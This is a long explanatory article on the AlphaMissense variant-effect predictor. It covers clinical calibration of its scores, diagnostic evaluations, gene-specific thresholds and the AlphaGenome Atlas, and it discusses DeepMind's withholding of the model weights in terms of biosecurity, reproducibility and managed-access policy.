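DeepMind's cut-off for "likely pathogenic", 0.564, is far below the lowest score that counts as evidence for pathogenicity. DeepMind set the cut-off to make the class accurate as a whole, whereas the calibration measures how strong the evidence from each individual score is. Bergquist and colleagues also object to DeepMind's statement that 32% of all missense variants are "likely pathogenic". In clinical use, the term means that several lines of evidence together make a variant at least 90% likely to cause disease, and a prediction alone cannot establish that.

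Take a variant that scores 0.6. DeepMind's catalogue lists it as likely pathogenic, but in the clinic the score earns no points. Suppose that the variant had a 10% chance of being pathogenic before anyone looked at the score, an assumption that geneticists have often used to turn the guidelines into probabilities. Its chance remains 10%. Under that assumption, each point roughly doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 9. A score of 0.85 would earn one point, multiply the odds by about 2.1 and raise the probability to 19%. A score of 0.95 would earn two points, a factor of 4.3, and raise it to 32%. A score of 0.995 would earn four points, a factor of 18.7:

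$$\frac{1}{9}\times 18.7\approx 2.1,\qquad \frac{2.1}{1+2.1}\approx 68\%$$

A laboratory may call a variant likely pathogenic only if it has at least six points, which raise the probability that it is pathogenic to 90%. The highest AlphaMissense score provides four points, so the variant remains "of uncertain significance" unless other evidence adds at least two more.

The factors in this example are smaller than the ratios in the calibration because Pejaver and colleagues assumed a lower starting probability, 4.41%, from which more evidence is needed to reach 90%. They estimated that this share of rare missense variants in disease genes is pathogenic. From that starting point, a variant that just meets the supporting, moderate or strong requirement has a 10%, 21% or 61% chance of being pathogenic, respectively.

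Some laboratory scientists worried that the new rules would assign strong evidence to too many variants. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* (Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues, 2024) checked this in 300 patients with suspected rare diseases. The typical patient had about 75 rare missense variants in known disease genes. Each of four older programs provided strong evidence of pathogenicity for about one of these variants and moderate evidence for three to five. A preliminary calibration of AlphaMissense gave similar numbers.

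Bergquist and colleagues recommend AlphaMissense as an alternative to the four older programs, though they found that it and the two other new programs offered "at best only modest improvements" over them. Its calibration may also be slightly too favourable, because DeepMind had used some ClinVar variants to tune it and the team removed none for that reason. Laboratories also risk counting a variant's rarity twice, since they treat it as separate evidence and AlphaMissense learned partly from how often variants occur. Kayaalp and colleagues consider this risk lower than for programs trained on clinical labels, but still meaningful.

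### Trials on variants from patients

*Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification for variants of uncertain significance* shows that AlphaMissense's predictions may change few classifications in practice. Researchers at Genomenon, which runs the Mastermind database, studied 5,845 variants from 59 genes linked to neurological and muscle disorders. When they added AlphaMissense's prediction as supporting evidence for the 1,141 variants of uncertain significance that had no computational evidence, only 56 moved up to likely pathogenic. All 56 already had five of the six points needed for that class. Replacing the computational evidence for all 5,845 variants with AlphaMissense's predictions changed the class of 142, or 2.4%.

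These counts would differ under the calibrated thresholds. The Genomenon team used DeepMind's cut-offs and gave every "likely pathogenic" prediction one point, which is too many for scores between 0.565 and 0.791 and too few for scores above 0.905.

AlphaMissense's "likely benign" label was unreliable in this set. Of the 248 variants that it called benign and experts had been able to classify, 116 were pathogenic. This was mainly because the set had more than eight times as many pathogenic as benign variants, so even a small error rate on the pathogenic ones meant that many were labelled benign. A laboratory testing patients with a clear inherited disease could face a similar imbalance once it has narrowed its search to a few suspicious variants.

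In *AlphaMissense prediction for the evaluation of missense variants in the diagnostic setting*, Krenn, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) studied 58 adults with neuromuscular disorders in Vienna. AlphaMissense labelled 31 of their 45 pathogenic variants likely pathogenic, 10 ambiguous and 4 likely benign. The four labelled likely benign are well-established causes of disease and were about 100 times more common in the population than the other pathogenic variants. Krenn and colleagues suspect that the variants' frequency led AlphaMissense to misclassify them. A harmful variant can become relatively common if the disease is recessive, because carriers of a single copy stay healthy. The four variants also affect amino acids that carry sugar molecules or hold parts of a protein together, and the model may have underestimated the importance of these roles.

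The same patients had 21 variants of uncertain significance, and AlphaMissense labelled 13 of them likely pathogenic. The 21 variants had a median score of 0.74, close to the 0.77 of the pathogenic variants. Krenn and colleagues favour the explanation that many of the 21 may cause disease, because their centre reports an uncertain variant only when it looks suspicious. The similar scores could also mean that the model cannot tell the two groups apart. Krenn and colleagues recommend using AlphaMissense to choose which uncertain variants to investigate further.

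### Thresholds for individual genes

One set of thresholds cannot suit every gene equally well. In *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants*, Ramadane-Morchadi, Rotenberg and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaMissense on variants in two regions of the BRCA1 protein. An assay had found 337 of these variants faulty and 1,182 functional. AlphaMissense separated the two groups with an auROC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for BayesDel, the program that ClinGen's expert panel for the gene had specified.

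AlphaMissense worked best with cut-offs near 0.7. Scores of 0.75 or more multiplied the odds that a variant was faulty by about seven, and scores of 0.65 or less divided them by about as much. Only 5% of variants fell in between, compared with 14% for BayesDel. Under the genome-wide thresholds, a score of 0.65 or 0.75 would not count as evidence either way. However, Ramadane-Morchadi and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same variants they used to measure the result, which tends to overstate how well cut-offs work. A third of the variants that scored 0.75 or more worked normally in the assay. Low scores were evidence that a variant was benign only when the amino acid was at least partly buried inside the protein.

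In *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) tried to give each gene its own thresholds. They estimated that the share of pathogenic variants among those seen in the population ranges from almost zero to 32% across genes, so the same score can justify very different conclusions in different genes. Only about 3% of disease genes have enough classified variants for a separate calibration. For the others, Chen and colleagues pooled variants from parts of proteins with similar score distributions.

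Researchers could calibrate gene-specific AlphaMissense thresholds for 98 genes. These thresholds matched the required likelihood ratios better than the genome-wide ones in 47 genes, equally well in 17 and worse in 34. The evidence that they improve AlphaMissense is still weak, because this margin could be due to chance ($p = 0.091$). The same approach gave a clearer improvement for REVEL.

### Combining predictions with experiments

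Laboratories can classify many more variants when they combine predictions with experimental results. In *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance*, Tejura, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered large-scale assays of 40 disease genes and converted each measurement into points. They then added points from variant effect predictors, with AlphaMissense, REVEL and MutPred2 as the candidates. From this evidence alone, they classified 12,135 of 16,115 uncertain variants (75%) as pathogenic or benign. They also provisionally classified 62% of about 90,000 possible variants that nobody had yet observed, so that laboratories could use these classifications if the variants appeared in patients.

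Fewer than 1% of the variants with known classifications received a conflicting result. That is impressive, but the check was not fully independent because Tejura and colleagues had used many ClinVar variants to calibrate the points. They also found that people in a large American biobank who carried variants with pathogenic evidence were more likely to have the associated disease. The contrast with Genomenon's result, where AlphaMissense resolved 56 of 1,141 variants, suggests that the experiments provided most of the evidence for classification. The 40 genes make up about 1% of clinically important genes, and most of the others have no such assay.

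### Availability and benefit to patients

EMBL-EBI shows AlphaMissense scores in Ensembl and UniProt, two standard databases of genes and proteins, and in the AlphaFold database of protein structures. The scores also appear in DECIPHER, which clinicians use to compare patients with rare diseases. In 2024, DeepMind opened the predictions to commercial use, which allowed companies to build them into the software that laboratories buy to annotate variants.

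The diagnostic studies measure how well AlphaMissense's predictions agree with experts or how many variants would change class. They did not follow patients to see whether using it led to an earlier diagnosis or better treatment, so the results do not show that patients are better off. A convincing trial would have to compare AlphaMissense with an older calibrated program such as REVEL, which a laboratory would otherwise use, and the benefit over REVEL may be small.

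DeepMind has since built AlphaMissense into a larger product, the *AlphaGenome Atlas*, released on 8 September 2026. It contains predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. Most of these changes lie outside the 2% of DNA that encodes proteins, so AlphaMissense cannot assess them. For these, the Atlas uses AlphaGenome, a DeepMind model that predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. Academic researchers can use the Atlas for free, but Scientific American reports that commercial users need a licence.

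The Atlas combines the two models' predictions into one variant impact score, which ranks a variant against all others in the genome. According to Fortune (2026), a score of 10 puts a variant in the top 10% and a score of 30 in the top 0.1%. The Atlas also breaks down each score to show whether it reflects a change to a protein, to a gene's activity or to splicing, the step in which cells cut and join a gene's message.

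Researchers at the University of Exeter were among the first to test the Atlas. NIHR Exeter BRC's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) describes it as a way to decide which variants to study first, and says that a higher impact score means a variant is more likely to cause disease. That is only roughly true, because the score ranks variants by their effect on function, and some variants, such as those that disable CPA1, can destroy a protein's function without causing illness. The score is also a rank rather than a likelihood ratio, so laboratories cannot convert it into PP3 points without a separate calibration. If they do convert it, they will have to avoid also counting AlphaMissense's score, which the impact score already includes.

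## The decision to withhold the weights, and reactions to it

Doctors and researchers who use AlphaMissense look up scores that DeepMind calculated in advance. They cannot run the trained model themselves because DeepMind did not release the weights. The company cited safety but published little to support this, so outsiders have to judge the decision mostly by its likely effects.

### What DeepMind released

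DeepMind published the predictions for human proteins, the model's code, and the data pipeline, which prepares the input for each variant. The code includes the training losses, the formulas that measure the network's errors during training. The project's description, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, presents the code as an "implementation reference" that is not meant for new predictions without the weights. The usage example runs with random numbers in place of the trained weights, so the score it returns is meaningless. The description also lists no training set, so anyone who wanted to train the network would probably have to reassemble one from public databases.

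DeepMind first released the predictions under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. *File descriptions*, the notes that accompanied the original data, invited researchers who needed further predictions for non-commercial work to email the company. On 13 March 2024, DeepMind switched to a licence that allows any use if the user gives credit. Its announcement, dated September 2023, now describes the predictions as free for commercial use and mentions the earlier restriction only in a note at the end. Illumina, the company behind PrimateAI-3D, now distributes AlphaMissense's predictions for use with its own annotation software. The new licence covers only the predictions, and DeepMind still withholds the weights from both companies and academics.

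### The safety rationale

In the *Science* paper, DeepMind said it held back parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications" (quoted in Johnson, 2024, *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*). According to MIT Technology Review, the company said that the limit mainly prevents predictions on non-human proteins, and that its responsible AI team and an outside biosafety expert, whom it did not name, had assessed the decision.

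DeepMind named no specific threat and does not appear to have published the assessment. The only real clue to what concerned it is the mention of non-human proteins. DeepMind released the human scores from the start, so it evidently did not consider them the problem.

Biosecurity researchers worry about AI tools that could help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) listed AlphaMissense among tools they thought could be used for good or harm. They argued that accurate predictions reduce the laboratory testing a biological project needs, whether its aim is a vaccine or a weapon. However, they did not examine AlphaMissense separately, and "design tool" describes it poorly because it only scores changes that a user proposes. They knew of no public record of anyone using such a tool to cause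 harm.

It is also unclear how well AlphaMissense would work on non-human proteins. Comparing related sequences works in any organism, but DeepMind fine-tuned the model on human and primate variants, and the published tests use human proteins. The model could be much less accurate on proteins from other species, and outsiders cannot measure this without the weights.

### Doubts about the motive

An anonymous expert in MIT Technology Review's report saw the decision as an effort to stop others from deploying the model. DeepMind denied this.

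DeepMind seems most likely to have restricted the predictions at first for commercial reasons, since a non-commercial licence would not stop anyone prepared to cause harm. It dropped the restriction after six months, which suggests that it had no firm plan to sell the human predictions or that it came to value wide use more. But this is poor evidence of why it withheld the weights, which could be commercially useful for other work, such as engineering proteins.

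Academics cannot have the weights either, which fits the safety explanation slightly better than the commercial one. If DeepMind had only wanted to keep out competitors, it could have shared the weights on non-commercial terms, as it later did with two other models. But it initially withheld the code of one of those models, AlphaFold 3, from everyone, and gave a commercial reason. Safety and commercial interest may both have influenced the AlphaMissense decision, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

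Few people seem to have criticised or defended the decision under their own names. Johnson, a doctoral student who works on computational protein engineering, defended it in passing while criticising the release of AlphaFold 3. He compared publishing the code without the weights to giving someone a recipe instead of a cake. He argued that this lets researchers rebuild and check the model, though slowly and expensively, without letting people with bad intentions copy it quickly.

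His argument depends on researchers being willing to pay to rebuild the model, which none seem to have done so far, and on the people who pose a risk being unable to afford it. Moulange and colleagues expected the risk to come first from well-resourced and technically skilled groups, such as state weapons programmes. Those groups are the most able to train a model from published code. Withholding the weights is a better obstacle to people with little money or expertise, but they would also find it hardest to make anything physical from a prediction.

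*Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor* (Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues, 2025) advises anyone who publishes a predictor to release its trained parameters, which is the opposite of Johnson's view. The 18 specialists who wrote it include developers of the rival program EVE. They do not discuss AlphaMissense's weights.

### What withholding can prevent

Keeping the weights private matters only if AlphaMissense can do something that public tools cannot. Anyone can run ESM-1v on a protein from any species, or train EVE on related protein sequences. ESCOTT, which needs no human variant data, roughly matches AlphaMissense on human proteins. If it also does so on proteins from other species, someone without access to AlphaMissense loses little by using a public tool. That is a large assumption, but DeepMind has published nothing to suggest that AlphaMissense has an unusual advantage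 on non-human proteins.

Later risk assessments have focused on other kinds of tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an index that rated 57 advanced biological tools, 13 of them as high concern and another 15 as needing case-by-case assessment. Eight of the 13 are fully open source, so one developer's caution does little to reduce the total risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) concentrated on tools that contribute materially to biological design and engineering. The Forum, an industry body to whose work DeepMind has contributed, largely set aside analytic tools, including those for harmless classification and interpretation. AlphaMissense is ordinarily used as an analytic tool of this kind, though using it on pathogens might not fit that category.

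The best argument for DeepMind's caution is that a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot retrieve them once people have downloaded them. In 2023, there was little experience in judging the risks of such a release. Wheeler (2025), in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, notes that even by early 2025 nobody had publicly reported a direct test of whether biological design tools could help someone cause harm. Given this uncertainty, waiting was reasonable, but it is only useful if the developer reconsiders as evidence comes in. DeepMind has not announced any review of the decision.

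### What researchers lose

The decision has little effect on diagnostic laboratories, because the published table includes nearly every single-letter missense variant they find in a patient. Researchers can also build new programs from the scores, as Muneeb and Ascher did for the classifier they released in 2026 with its code and scores for 90.6 million variants.

Researchers who study other species lose more without the weights. A veterinary geneticist who finds a variant in a dog cannot get an AlphaMissense score for it. The score at the matching position in the human protein may be a reasonable substitute if the two proteins are very similar, but it becomes less reliable the more they differ. Researchers also cannot use the non-human scans in ProteinGym to test how well AlphaMissense works outside humans.

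Even for human proteins, the table has gaps, because it scores one change at a time in a fixed version of each protein from a 2021 database release. Many people carry a second variant in the same protein, and one change can alter the effect of another. A researcher with the weights could enter a patient's actual sequence, although DeepMind has not shown that the model would handle such combinations well. Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues point out that access to a method also lets researchers recalculate scores with other reference genomes, which could matter for populations that the standard genome represents poorly. Livesey and Marsh had to drop three older predictors from their ranking because nobody could run them on newly tested proteins any more. AlphaMissense has avoided this so far because its table is so large.

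Without the weights, researchers also cannot fine-tune AlphaMissense on their own data. *Fine-tuning the ESM2 protein language model to understand the functional impact* (2024) describes such work on missense variants with ESM2, whose weights are public. With the weights, a laboratory might try to train AlphaMissense to distinguish the PTEN variants that cause tumours from those associated with autism, which its single score does badly. Other programs can use the published scores as input, but the scores contain much less information than the network's inner layers.

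Finally, nobody outside DeepMind can fully reproduce the results. Researchers can compare the published scores with any human data, as dozens of groups have done, but they cannot check that the published code produces those scores or remove parts of the trained network to see what each contributes. Retraining the model would not completely solve this, because training involves chance and two runs of the same code produce somewhat different weights. This is one reason why Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues consider releasing the weights crucial.

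### Could someone retrain it?

No group seems to have published a retrained AlphaMissense. The cost would depend on how much of the training a group had to repeat. Moulange and colleagues estimated that RoseTTAFold, an open program that predicts protein structures, took four weeks to train on eight graphics processors, at a cost of about $10,000 in 2023. Projects that copied AlphaFold needed far more. OpenFold, which Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University co-founded in 2021, sought millions of dollars' worth of computing power from drug companies, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

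*OpenProteinSet* (2023) describes one of OpenFold's training runs, on 44 high-end processors. To save money, the team generated some of the training data with AlphaFold 2's weights. On 90 test domains (parts of proteins that fold on their own), OpenFold scored 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference within the margin of error. Because AlphaMissense's network is a modified AlphaFold, a group that wanted to rebuild it could save much more by starting from the public weights of AlphaFold 2 or OpenFold. The group would still have to add the masked-amino-acid task, assemble the variant data and repeat the fine-tuning.

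The project therefore looks feasible for a well-funded group, which makes withholding the weights a weaker barrier. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, note that a competent user with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can produce a model that performs as well. They add that withholding only the weights can still work if training is too expensive.

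The lack of a copy may be due more to low demand than to difficulty. Most people who want AlphaMissense want its scores for human variants, and DeepMind probably reduced the incentive to copy the model by publishing those scores in a large table. People had a stronger reason to copy AlphaFold 3 because DeepMind barred companies from using it. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that a consortium led by AlQuraishi has since built OpenFold3, which companies can use to develop drugs. Wheeler, who has worked as a consultant for DeepMind, warns that restrictions can encourage unofficial copies with less oversight.

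### AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome

When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, a later biology model, in May 2024, it offered a free server but withheld the code. This caused far more protest than the AlphaMissense decision had. Ten scientists wrote a letter of complaint to *Nature*, which had published the AlphaFold 3 paper, and more than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 28 May. Pushmeet Kohli told *Nature*'s reporter that DeepMind had to balance scientific access against the commercial interests of Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery spin-off. Kohli soon promised a version that academics could download.

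*Nature*'s editor-in-chief appeared to suggest that biosecurity had been a reason for publishing without the code. Johnson replied that DeepMind had never said so and should have stated any such concern directly. He seems to have missed *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, which DeepMind published on the day of the announcement. In it, Griffin, Howard and colleagues explain that the company had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that it could release the model safely. This supports Johnson's case, because it makes biosecurity a weak reason for withholding the code.

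The document also makes the explanation for withholding AlphaMissense's weights look weak. Griffin and colleagues compared AlphaFold 3 with already available structure prediction tools and found no material increase in risk. DeepMind has not published a similar comparison of AlphaMissense with EVE, ESM-1v or other open predictors. A large advantage on proteins of concern might justify keeping the weights private, but by the same reasoning, finding no advantage would favour releasing them.

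DeepMind also tried a narrower safeguard on the AlphaFold 3 server, which blocked a small number of viral protein sequences. The company called this an experiment because nobody yet knows how best to screen such requests. A similar server for AlphaMissense could score proteins from dogs or mice while blocking those from selected viruses. It would help many of the researchers who now get no predictions, but they still couldn't inspect the model in ways that require the weights.

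Non-commercial users can now download AlphaFold 3's weights. In 2026, DeepMind also released AlphaGenome's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Independent reports that the release is for non-commercial research and that a commercial version is in early testing. About 3,000 scientists from 160 countries had already used the model through an API, which let their programs send requests to the model on DeepMind's computers.

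Of the three models, AlphaMissense has the most open predictions, which companies may use freely, but its weights are the most restricted. The models pose different risks, so treating them differently was not necessarily inconsistent. AlphaGenome, for instance, learned from human and mouse data and does not assess proteins from pathogens. AlphaFold 3, however, handles proteins from any organism, and DeepMind let academics have its weights.

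### Proposals for managed access

Managed access means giving a model only to users who meet certain conditions. In January 2026, Carter and Butchello set out a detailed proposal for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, drawing on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. It sorts tools into four risk levels and sets looser conditions for using an API than for downloading a model, because the developer can monitor API use and cut off a user.

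| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who can download the full model | Who can use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein interacts with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General protein model without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
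| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens, with new experimental data | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason for access |

Carter and Butchello's examples do not include AlphaMissense. Like the level 1 example, it produces scores from sequences and structural information, but its breadth might move it to level 2. At level 1, DeepMind would publish the weights. At level 2, it would give them to people who could show a link to a relevant institution, and anyone could use an API. Even at level 4, an approved researcher with a suitable project could obtain the full model. DeepMind's refusal to share AlphaMissense's weights with anyone is therefore stricter than their proposal for the most dangerous tools.

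Managed access requires developers to pay for hosting, legal work and staff to check applicants, which many university groups cannot afford. The checks can also favour researchers at wealthy, established institutions. Wheeler adds that a person who passes every check may still have bad intentions, and a downloaded copy can spread further than its licence allows. The expense should be a smaller obstacle for DeepMind, which already runs a public server for AlphaFold 3 and restricts who can download that model's weights.
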